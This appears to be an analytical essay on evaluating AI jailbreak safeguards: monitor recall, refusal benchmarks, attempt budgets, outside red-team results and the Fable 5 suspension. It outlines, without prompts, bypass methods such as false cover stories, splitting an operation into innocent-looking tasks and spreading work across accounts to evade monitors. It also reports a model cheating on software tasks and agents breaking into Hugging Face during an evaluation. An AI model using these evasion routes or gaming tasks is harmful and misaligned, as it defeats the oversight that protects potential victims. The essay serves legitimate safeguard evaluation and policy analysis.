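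Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 cyber conversations is harmful and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million conversations, it would catch 806 harmful ones and interrupt 9,990 harmless ones, or about twelve harmless conversations for each harmful one caught. OpenAI could raise recall by accepting more of these interruptions, so a change in recall means little without the false-alarm rate. OpenAI doesn't print that rate next to the recall figure.

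OpenAI describes the reasoning monitor's performance for both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra as comparable to its performance for GPT-5.5. The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones therefore probably reflects the new activation classifiers and stricter rules about what to block, rather than a tenfold improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

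### Scores on a fixed set of jailbreaks

The most quoted figure for Astra comes from a different test, OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had attacker models, including GPT-Red, write prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models. It then gave each model the same fixed set of prompts and counted how often it refused to give unsafe help.

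| Share refused | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |

The gap in cyber is larger than sampling noise would explain, since OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals are 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The width of these intervals suggests a set of roughly 350 prompts, of which about 30 worked on Astra.

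It is harder to tell how much of the gap reflects better safeguards, because the prompts were aimed at the older models. Suppose two equally strong models each withstand 95% of attacks but fail on different ones. If both are tested on 1,000 attacks that beat the first model, the first scores 0% and the second about 95%. OpenAI says it expected lower scores from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for this reason.

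The same effect makes it pointless to compare domains. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the cyber jailbreaks and only 5.8% of the high-risk biology ones, but this doesn't show that its biology training was far weaker, because the attacker models may simply have been better at finding biology prompts that worked on Sol. AISI's experts found the opposite pattern on an unnamed system, where the biology safeguards took them much longer to break than those for other subjects. Some of the difference from Sol's results is because they were attacking a whole system.

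Astra's training included jailbreaks written by attacker models, so it might have learned to recognise their style, which would inflate its test scores. To guard against this, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each test set from a held-out attacker, one it hadn't used to produce training data. OpenAI doesn't report the two halves separately, but even if all of Astra's failures on the cyber test set were in the held-out half, it would have refused 83% of those prompts. Astra has therefore learned more than how to recognise the attackers it trained against.

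But the held-out attacker was also trying to beat earlier models, so its prompts have the same bias in favor of the newer model. To remove that bias, OpenAI would have to give one attacker equal time to search for attacks on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, then compare its success rates.

A high refusal score can also come from refusing too much. GPT-6 Luna, the small, cheap model of the family, beat the larger GPT-6 Sol in cyber, and OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, including legitimate requests. The biology results for the larger models are more informative because OpenAI measured errors in both directions, this time on requests held out from training:

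- GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 4.2% of severe requests and refused 8.3% of harmless ones.
- GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers to 5.7% and refused only 1.1% of harmless requests.
- Astra gave unsafe answers to 0.2% and refused 2.2% of harmless requests.

GPT-5.6 Sol mostly reduced one kind of error by increasing the other. Astra almost eliminated the unsafe answers with a small increase in refusals, which is better evidence of progress than the rise from 59% to 91.5%.

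Cyber safeguards measurably hinder defenders. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which a defender may need to show that a flaw is real. It completed 92% under Daybreak Blue, a trusted access setting for vetted defenders.

### Surviving a budget of attempts

Tests with fixed prompts try each prompt once, but real attackers read the refusal, change something and try again. OpenAI therefore also runs a multi-turn test in which attackers based on its internal red-teaming adapt to the model's answers over a conversation. It reports the worst case over *n* attempts, so the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*.

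This rule is demanding. If a model withstands each attempt with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, it withstands all *n* attempts with probability *q*ⁿ. A model that withstands 99% of attempts therefore has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of withstanding 100 of them.

| Withstands one attempt | Withstands 10 | Withstands 100 | Withstands 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
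| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine in the share of attacks a model resists, such as an improvement from 99% to 99.9%, lets it withstand about ten times as many attempts. A chart of single-attempt results would barely show that improvement, which is the main reason to report the attempt budget.

The attempts in a real test aren't independent, and the shape of the curve shows how far they are from independence. Suppose a model always fails on one scenario in 100 and never on the others. It also withstands 99% of single attempts on average, but its score stays at 99% however large the budget. A steep fall in the curve means that repeated tries make success much more likely, so account bans should help a lot by limiting the number of tries. If the curve is flat, the weakness is confined to particular scenarios, and an attacker who knows them needs only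 one try.

Grading errors also accumulate as the number of attempts grows. If a model never gives harmful help but the grader wrongly marks 0.5% of its answers as harmful, the model would score only 61% over 100 attempts. OpenAI warns that both the model and the grader have to be robust at high budgets, so it expects scores to vary more. A grader that misses harmful answers makes the model look more robust than it is.

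On this test, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, and OpenAI called the results "directional rather than definitive". Astra did better than both. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of Astra's training and describes them as quite different from the attackers used in training. They also adapt to each model they attack, which puts older models at less of a disadvantage than fixed prompts do. This makes Astra's improvement on this test the more convincing of the two jailbreak results. Astra's score can't be compared with those of much earlier models, because OpenAI replaced its previous jailbreak benchmark with this harder one shortly before GPT-5.4.

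The budget test still doesn't measure resistance to universal jailbreaks, OpenAI's main concern in cyber. A model fails if it gives a single unsafe answer, even if the attack would work on no other request. A model could score badly because of many small, unrelated failures, or score well despite a rare weakness that would allow a universal jailbreak.

### One layer at a time

Both jailbreak tests target only the model, and the recall figure covers only the monitor, so these results can't be combined into a score for the whole product.

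Astra failed on 8.5% of the fixed cyber jailbreaks. If its monitor caught 80.6% of those failures, the rate GPT-5.6's monitor achieved on its own test set, roughly 1.6% of the attacks would get past both. But a prompt that disguises a request well enough to get past the model may also get past the monitor. If that always happened, 8.5% of the attacks would succeed. The true rate depends on how often the model and the monitor fail on the same prompt. Only a test with all the safeguards switched on can measure that, such as the one in which OpenAI ran its best GPT-5.6 jailbreak on CyberGym.

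A score for a single layer can miss improvements to other layers. For GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI significantly strengthened the system around the model, adding activation classifiers and covering more known universal jailbreaks. The cyber refusal score, which measures only the model, rose from 57% for GPT-5.5 to 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is within the margin of error. For Astra in September, OpenAI invested more in the model itself, and the score rose by 32.5 points.

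In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs capability tests at the model's highest reasoning setting and safety evaluations at the lowest, because the lowest covers the vast majority of use. Testing safety at the lowest setting is a reasonable way to estimate what ordinary users will see, but an attacker can choose the setting and will probably want the one at which the model is most capable.

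The type of test data can determine whether a new model appears better or worse than its predecessor. On difficult examples from real use, compliance with the cyber policy fell from 96.4% for GPT-5.4 to 92.8% for GPT-5.5, doubling the failure rate. On synthetic examples, compliance rose from 97.3% to 97.5%, so a system card with only the synthetic result would have shown a small improvement.

### What the cards record about outside tests

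System cards are also where most readers learn what outside testers found. The details vary a lot, even between tests of the same model.

| Model and tester | Inside access | Effort | Requests | Version tested | Finding | Fix and retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, UK AISI, cyber | Not stated | Six hours to develop the attack | From OpenAI, number not stated | Before several later updates | Universal jailbreak | Updates made; retest failed because of a configuration fault |
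| GPT-5.5, unnamed experts, cyber | Not stated | Not stated | Priority misuse prompts, number not stated | Several, including launch version | High-severity jailbreaks, number not stated | Launch version blocked the verified ones |
| GPT-5.6, UK AISI, cyber | Monitor's reasoning, policy wording, classifier labels | "Often" hours per jailbreak | Not stated | Several rounds | Universal jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI worked on fixes; no retest of launch version reported |
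| GPT-5.6, four private organisations, cyber and biology | Monitor's reasoning, classifier labels | More than a month, hours not stated | Number not stated | Changed during testing | Number not stated | All findings mitigated; retest by testers not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, four private organisations | Blocking decisions at each stage | Not stated | ExploitBench for cyber | Not stated | No jailbreak met the criteria | Nothing to fix |
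| GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio, biology | Not stated | Not stated | BioTIER, number not stated | A version with safeguards on | Refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse | Not stated |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio, biology | Versions with classifiers off and on | Under three weeks | Included a benchmark on evading screening | Early and updated versions | Early model rarely refused on that benchmark with classifiers off | Updated version refused every request on it |
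| Claude Fable 5, bounty participants (reported by HEAL Security) | Not reported | Over 1,000 hours | Not reported | Before launch | No universal jailbreak | Nothing to fix |

The most complete row, for GPT-6.2 Astra, draws on a report that SecureBio published itself. The most serious omission from OpenAI's cards is the total number of hours that went into each result.

Evidence from retests is almost as limited. In the cyber rows, UK AISI's failed attempt on GPT-5.5 is the closest any outside tester came to trying to bypass the fixes in a launch version.

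The table leaves out capability tests, such as the Zero Energy runs in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Some outside organisations named in system cards ran only capability tests, so a reader who counts every organisation named will overestimate how many tried to break the protections.

In the Astra card's PDF, the scores for the model alone start on page 13. The chapter that covers the safeguards starts on page 71, and the safeguards come after a long account of the model's capabilities. Anyone who stops at the robustness chapter will see the 91.5% figure but miss the jailbreaks that OpenAI's own searches found.

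### What "mitigated" covers

OpenAI writes of the tests that four private organisations ran on GPT-5.6: "All findings from this testing were mitigated before launch." This covers only attacks that these testers found and reported. It does not show that the model launched without other known jailbreaks, or without jailbreaks at all.

A few lines later, the wording about UK AISI is more cautious. OpenAI "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported, but UK AISI still expected to find similar ones. This wording doesn't establish whether OpenAI succeeded with all the reported jailbreaks, or whether a fix covers close variations of an attack or only the reported version.

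"Before launch" in the July card must mean before the general release on 9 July. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a small group of trusted partners had already received the models on 26 June, at the US government's request. The private testers were still working then, and some of the attacks may have worked on the version the partners were using. The risk was probably small, since OpenAI had told the government who the partners were.

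The corresponding sentence in the GPT-5.5 card says that the launch configuration blocked all "verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns". Each qualification narrows the claim. Suppose testers submitted 40 attacks, and OpenAI reproduced 25 and rated 15 of those as high severity. The sentence would be true even if the launch configuration blocked only those 15. Each filter is reasonable, because some reports are mistaken and others are trivial, but OpenAI applies the filters itself and doesn't print the number of attacks at each stage.

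Short summaries leave out even more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says that the model is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't mention the new jailbreaks that OpenAI's own searches found. The full card reports them and adds that OpenAI is still testing the mitigations. More reassuringly, it also reports that cyber jailbreaks from earlier reports produced no qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, and neither did systematic variations of known attacks. The result for variations matters because it covers more than the exact attacks that OpenAI had already seen.

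### Companies that summarise their own examiners

In most of these tests, the developer decides what counts as a violation, often supplies the requests, judges which reports are serious and writes the published account. Private testers also depend on the developer for future work, which gives them some reason not to insist that the account include embarrassing statements.

OpenAI publishes many unfavorable results, which is the strongest evidence that it isn't whitewashing its tests. It disclosed the six-hour jailbreak, the faulty version it gave UK AISI and the universal jailbreaks in every round on GPT-5.6. Even thezvi, often a critic of the company, credited it with reporting plainly that the GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. These disclosures make it unlikely that OpenAI simply deletes unwelcome results, but they can't show what else the testers would have written.

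For capability tests, readers can sometimes check a developer's summary against the outside tester's own report. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often on its software tasks, and didn't consider the resulting score a robust measurement. OpenAI's summary links to METR's full report and adds a fairly benign explanation, that the cheating may come from better instruction following and from training for persistence. OpenAI summarises UK AISI's safeguard results for GPT-5.6 in one paragraph, with no link to a fuller report.

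OpenAI has a reason to treat safeguard tests differently, because publishing the details could help attackers. The public chapter on GPT-5.6's safeguards summarizes an internal report and leaves out such details. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, worked from the internal version. AISI's ten-minute jailbreak, for example, relied on a vulnerability that was already public. A full report on a universal jailbreak could give every reader the same shortcut, and even a description of the general approach might save a skilled attacker days.

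That argument justifies withholding the attack, the policy wording and the classifier's weak points. It applies much less to the empty cells in the table, because an attacker learns almost nothing useful from the number of requests in a test, the total hours testers spent, the version they attacked or whether they could attack it again after the fix. A low number of hours could reveal that a model is weak, but OpenAI has already published one such number, and a criminal choosing a target can easily find out which models are weak.

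The cards also change after publication, so a quotation needs a date. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the alignment tests to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It later corrected some health scores that had come from a misconfigured evaluation. Both changes are in the card's public log. Such a log would be even more useful for safeguards, where a result can go out of date as soon as OpenAI changes a classifier. Without describing the attacks, OpenAI could record that UK AISI had spent another 40 hours on the current version and found two more universal jailbreaks, or none.

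## What came to light after release

Release exposes a model's safeguards to far more people than any earlier test, and what they find is evidence of how good the tests were. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, after researchers at Amazon found a way around its cyber safeguards. The finding led to the withdrawal even though it didn't contradict Anthropic's earlier statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

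### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a risky request, the system routes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at launch. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

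Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a universal jailbreak, but that result alone gives much too favourable a picture, because UK AISI was getting close. On launch day Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, wrote that within a few hours of access the team had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, it sometimes kept working through several steps of malicious tool use. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as calling this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak.

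On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the department had used national security export controls, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that a US official confirmed the directive. The order didn't cover Americans, so "ban" is a loose description, but Anthropic shut everyone out because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

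The government's reasons are less clear. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon's researchers, though some observers first linked the order to UK AISI's jailbreak. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, relays the claim that the White House was worried about China's access to the model. That would explain an order aimed at foreigners, but a restriction by nationality wouldn't stop an American from using the same jailbreak.

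ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon apparently told Anthropic about the issue first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed it with US officials. An online digest, *US Bans Anthropic's Fable 5 Over Unpatched Jailbreak* (2026), claims that Anthropic declined to patch the flaw. This claim is unconfirmed, and neither of Anthropic's statements mentions a refusal.

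### A request to fix some code

Anthropic describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. According to Willison (2026), the security expert Katie Moussouris confirmed this in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

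This wasn't a universal jailbreak under any of the definitions that developers use. Anthropic says it gave access to a single behaviour that the safeguards should have blocked, and that this was routine defensive work. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every other model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 100 security experts made a similar argument in an open letter against the order, according to *Banned for fixing bugs* (2026).

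These comparisons are good evidence that Amazon's results would have been of little use to an attacker, but weaker evidence that the technique is harmless, because the targets were easy. Fable 5 is dangerous mainly if someone can use it to find flaws that other models miss, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. If a program has ten flaws and any good model can find nine of them, a test on those nine can't show whether the jailbreak would also reveal the tenth. Anthropic could find out by running the technique on code where Mythos 5 succeeds and GPT-5.5 fails, but it reports no such test.

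The exploit is also hard to dismiss as a borderline case, because Fable 5's classifiers should block exploit writing. The safeguards failed there, even though the code was unremarkable.

Anthropic's broader defence relies on a safety margin of probably harmless requests that its classifiers also block, so an attack that gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only those requests. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The design is sensible, but it means more things count as a jailbreak. GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without any bypass, so nobody would have reported that as a jailbreak. A count of reported jailbreaks can therefore make the more cautious developer look worse.

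### What had changed by July

Anthropic's main fix was a new classifier, trained in close cooperation with the government, that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The failure of the old safeguards had prompted the department's order, yet its own testers apparently thought well of them. Anthropic doesn't say how CAISI tested the safeguards.

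The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. This was hard to avoid because the attack resembled one of the most common requests programmers make. Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifier to reduce these errors.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for security risks, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. According to GovConWire, Mythos 5 had already returned on 26 June for a limited group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

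### Whether GPT-5.6 got easier treatment

Eight days after Fable 5 returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public and disclosed in the system card the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found. Forkast calls this a "policy asymmetry", because the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks were potentially more severe than the one that had led to Fable 5 being taken offline.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
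| Who found the jailbreak | Amazon researchers | UK AISI |
| What it unlocked | Finding flaws in code, with exploit code in one case | Many cyber requests, including long agentic tasks |
| When the government stepped in | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| What the government did | Ordered export controls, 12 to 30 June | Asked for a limited preview, which ran from 26 June to 9 July |
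| What the developer did | Trained a classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts with the technique | Worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks |

Forkast is right if the jailbreaks are the only consideration, but the US government did intervene in the release of GPT-5.6. It had to clear customers before they could use the preview (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The preview also gave OpenAI time to work on the known jailbreaks before the public release, whereas Anthropic was already serving Fable 5 to customers when the order came.

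The models' abilities may also justify treating them somewhat differently, since a government could reasonably tolerate fewer gaps in the safeguards around a more capable model. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its Critical level in cybersecurity, while Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

It isn't clear what rule, if any, both decisions followed. If any known bypass were enough to stop a release, GPT-5.6 would have had trouble passing, because UK AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks even after the fixes. The order against Fable 5 would be unjustified if only a universal jailbreak were enough. A rule that weighed the jailbreak against the model's capability might account for both decisions, but the June letter, as Anthropic describes it, contained no such rule.

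Others suspect political motives. *Banned for fixing bugs* cites Axios's sources as blaming "personality differences" between Anthropic and the administration, and ITPro notes that the Pentagon had recently named the company a supply-chain risk. Outsiders can't easily check these motives, but they can more easily assess Anthropic's warning in June that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Such a standard would have stopped the release of GPT-5.6, for example.

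### From a report to a regression test

OpenAI and Anthropic follow roughly the same routine when someone reports a jailbreak after launch. They reproduce it, patch the safeguards and test the patch. OpenAI also does regression testing, rerunning old jailbreaks against later versions.

Anthropic is creating a team to monitor its main report submission channels around the clock, and OpenAI has a 24-hour response programme. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks.

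Reproducing an attack can be difficult because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak works in 30% of attempts, a team that tries it three times has about a 34% chance of seeing only failures, and might wrongly close the report. With ten attempts, that chance falls to about 3%.

A patch for a reported jailbreak has to block more than the exact attack in the report, without blocking too many ordinary requests. A classifier could learn to recognise the wording of one prompt and miss a paraphrase. If the attack was framed as a request to review code, the classifier could also learn to block all such requests, which would stop the attack but make the product much less useful to programmers. A retest therefore needs variations of the attack and a large set of harmless requests that resemble it.

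Even a good patch can stop working later. Anthropic plans to relax its new classifier to reduce false alarms, which could let the old attack through again. A patch may also not carry over to a new model. OpenAI, for example, trains its activation classifiers separately for each model because the patterns of internal activity differ.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to the models in ChatGPT, shows how much behaviour can change between versions a month apart. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on cyber refusals rose from 98.1% to 99.9% on examples from real use but fell from 99.8% to 98.2% on synthetic ones. These scores are for the model without its safeguards, and some of the change may be noise. OpenAI kept the July safeguards for the August models, but the card doesn't report retesting UK AISI's jailbreaks on the new models.

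### How quickly patches come and how much they cover

There is little public evidence on how quickly developers can patch a jailbreak. Anthropic needed at most 18 days for its new classifier, but those days included a review with the government, and the classifier may have been ready much sooner. OpenAI fixed the conventional software flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Classifier patches probably take longer, since the developer has to train the classifier and check it for false alarms. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card nor its *Path to Astra* gives a typical time for patching a jailbreak.

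Faster patching helps only after someone reports the attack. If criminals discover a jailbreak 60 days before a researcher does, and the patch takes four days, they have 64 days to use it. Halving the patching time would save two days, while halving the researcher's delay would save 30. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep paying people to attack their safeguards after launch.

It is also unclear how well patches stop close variants. Anthropic's 99% figure covers only the specific technique in Amazon's report. Systematic variations of known attacks produced no qualifying exploit on GPT-6 Astra, whereas UK AISI's testers kept finding new jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 as OpenAI patched it. Both results could be right, because software that varies a known attack may stay close to the original, while an expert who understands why the patch works can look for a way around it.

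### How real attackers got help

Criminals and spies can use kinds of attack that red teams don't look for. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group probably sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations. A few attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a small number of important decisions in each operation.

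The attackers got this help by falsely telling Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and by giving it small tasks that looked innocent in isolation. Anthropic calls this jailbreaking, which is fair in a broad sense. But the attackers mostly avoided asking openly forbidden questions, so they didn't need a technical trick to make the model answer them.

The cover story was arguably a universal jailbreak, since the attackers used it for many kinds of task. It might still have done badly in a typical test, because a model may refuse blatantly harmful requests even when a tester adds the story to each one. The safeguards could then pass a test for universal jailbreaks and still let through a whole attack split into harmless-looking pieces.

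Amazon's researchers also succeeded with a plausible request, although they were testing the safeguards. Pre-release tests should therefore include attackers who start with a complete operation, divide it up as they like and lie about its purpose. Testers should report how much of the operation the attackers completed before the safeguards stopped them. OpenAI's CyberGym test is closer to this than a list of questions, but the developer chooses the tasks and applies a jailbreak it has already found.

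Defenders can recognise an attack split into pieces only if they look at several pieces together. For Astra, OpenAI has expanded the context its monitors receive for high-risk users, so that they can catch misuse across conversations. An attacker could respond by spreading the work over several accounts or several companies' models, so that each monitor would receive only part of it.

The 2025 campaign is also weaker evidence about current safeguards than about those of its time. Fable 5's classifiers block many security tasks even when the user has a legitimate purpose, so a false identity alone should help attackers less than it did then. They would probably have to disguise the task as well, as in Amazon's test.

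Developers can also replay known incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that its production safeguards would have prevented the attack. This is useful evidence that the safeguards can detect such behaviour, but it doesn't show how well they would work against a person trying to get round them, because the agents broke in during an evaluation, with no malicious user directing them.

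### The attacks nobody noticed

Unlike pre-release tests, records of misuse concern the real product and people who actually wanted to do harm. But they include only the attackers someone noticed. A group with a universal jailbreak that also fooled the monitors might leave nothing for a developer to report, so the records probably overrepresent careless attackers relative to skilled ones. The spies of 2025 got by with lying and dividing up tasks, but this doesn't show that universal jailbreaks are rare among criminals.

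Developers could roughly estimate how many jailbreaks they miss by comparing those their monitors flag with those outside researchers report. Suppose researchers report 20 working jailbreaks, and the monitors had already flagged 15 of them. That suggests the monitors detect about 75% of jailbreaks. If they have flagged 60 in total, there are probably about 80 in use, and the monitors have missed about 20. The true number is likely to be higher, because jailbreaks that are hard for monitors to detect may also be hard for researchers to find, and criminals take more care to hide than researchers do.

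A developer can check more directly by searching its recent logs for anyone who used a jailbreak before it was reported. Anthropic's 30-day retention period covers the three days that Fable 5 was on sale in June. In its account of the suspension, Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone besides Amazon's researchers had used the technique.

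## From hours of attack to an estimate of risk

UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, while participants in Anthropic's 2024 programme spent about 4,720 hours without producing one. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm attackers would do with it, which can't be worked out from these hours alone. Simple statistics can turn the hours into a range of plausible times for finding a universal jailbreak, but estimating risk also requires assumptions about who the attackers are, how long they would persist and how fast the developer would respond.

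### One find, or none

The simplest assumption is that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, so each hour of searching has the same chance of success however many hours came before it. If a search takes *m* hours on average, the chance that it is still unsuccessful after *t* hours is e^(−t/m), where e is about 2.718. Search times vary widely under this assumption. With an average of six hours, 15% of searches would end within the first hour and 14% would last more than twelve.

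We can estimate a range for the true average by ruling out values that would make a success after six hours very surprising. If the average were 237 hours, testers would have had only a 2.5% chance of succeeding within six. If it were 1.6 hours, there would have been only a 2.5% chance of the search lasting six hours or more. The 95% interval for the average therefore runs from 1.6 to 237 hours. We get these limits by setting e^(−6/*m*) equal to 0.025 and then to 0.975, and solving for the average, *m*.

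The top of this interval is nearly 150 times the bottom, and the same ratio applies to any single timed find, whether it took six hours or 600. A few more finds would narrow it quickly:

| Jailbreaks found, at six hours each on average | 95% interval for the true average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 237 hours |
| 2 | 2.2 to 50 hours |
| 5 | 2.9 to 18 hours |
| 10 | 3.5 to 13 hours |

If OpenAI published how many hours UK AISI took to find each universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6, readers would learn far more than they do from "often within hours".

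A search that finds no universal jailbreak can only put an upper limit on how often participants would find one. If they needed *m* hours on average, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would be e^(−4720/m). Setting this to 5% gives an *m* of roughly 1,570 hours. So with 95% confidence, participants would find universal jailbreaks less often than once per 1,570 hours. The true rate could be far lower, or zero. It could also be a bit higher than this limit, because the 4,720 hours were an estimate. At the bottom of Anthropic's range for them, 3,242 hours, the limit becomes one per 1,080 hours.

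Dividing by three works for any search that finds nothing, and FAR.AI used the same reasoning to put a lower bound on the price of jailbreaks it hadn't found. To establish that a universal jailbreak takes at least 10,000 hours on average, a developer would need 30,000 hours of testing without finding one. At about $20 per hour, the rate Anthropic's bounty worked out to, that testing would cost about $600,000, which a large AI company could easily afford.

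### When the rate isn't constant

Testers learn as they go, so their later hours are more likely to produce a jailbreak than their earlier ones. The 183 active participants in Anthropic's programme averaged 26 hours each. In a later bounty, the only high-risk attack on the company's newest classifiers took 30 hours to find. If that is typical, many of the 183 stopped before they had much chance of succeeding. The constant-rate calculation counts their work the same as ten people spending 472 hours each, even though that would have been a much harder test.

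Participants also differ in skill. The 1,570-hour bound is based on the average hour of work across the whole group, but the risk comes largely from the most skilled attackers. Suppose three of the 183 participants could each find a universal jailbreak in 50 hours on average and the other 180 never would. At 26 hours each, the three would work 78 hours in total, and the chance that they all failed would be e^(−78/50), or 21%. It would then be unsurprising for the programme to find no universal jailbreak, even though a skilled criminal would need about 50 hours rather than 1,570.

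Patching a safeguard makes earlier hours of testing less relevant. If a developer changes a classifier after 4,000 of the 4,720 hours, only the last 720 test the new version, and the bound weakens from one find per 1,570 hours to one per 240. That is too pessimistic when the change is small, since most of what defeated the earlier attacks is still there. But Anthropic's 2024 prototype refused too many harmless requests to be sold as a product, and the 1,570-hour bound doesn't carry over to the classifiers that replaced it.

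Attackers working in parallel need less calendar time. For one person, 1,570 hours is most of a working year. A modest online community of 200 people, each searching for ten hours a week, would put in that many hours in five and a half days, though duplicated work would make the search take somewhat longer.

Even a low chance of a break per attempt can add up over repeated attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, publishes the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in November 2026 gave 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one break after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and a break here means that one attack worked,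 which is much less than a universal jailbreak.

### Arguing that the risk is acceptable

Engineers in other industries also have to decide from test results whether a system is safe enough to use, and they often write a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of the term from the UK Ministry of Defence, which calls it a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument for a weak AI model can be that it isn't capable of giving dangerous help, but once a model has that capability, the argument has to rest on the safeguards.

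The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for such an argument. A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions. It then lists the safeguards, including those that limit who gets access and those that keep the others working over time. Third, it gathers evidence, with third parties either collecting or checking it. Fourth, it plans regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks appear. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together are enough.

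Most published claims fall short at the first step. UK AISI suggests turning a usage rule, such as "users are not allowed to" launch attacks, into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from launching them. OpenAI's aim of making universal jailbreaks take "considerable time and effort" is closer to a requirement than a usage rule is, but it includes no number, so no test result could clearly show that OpenAI had missed it.

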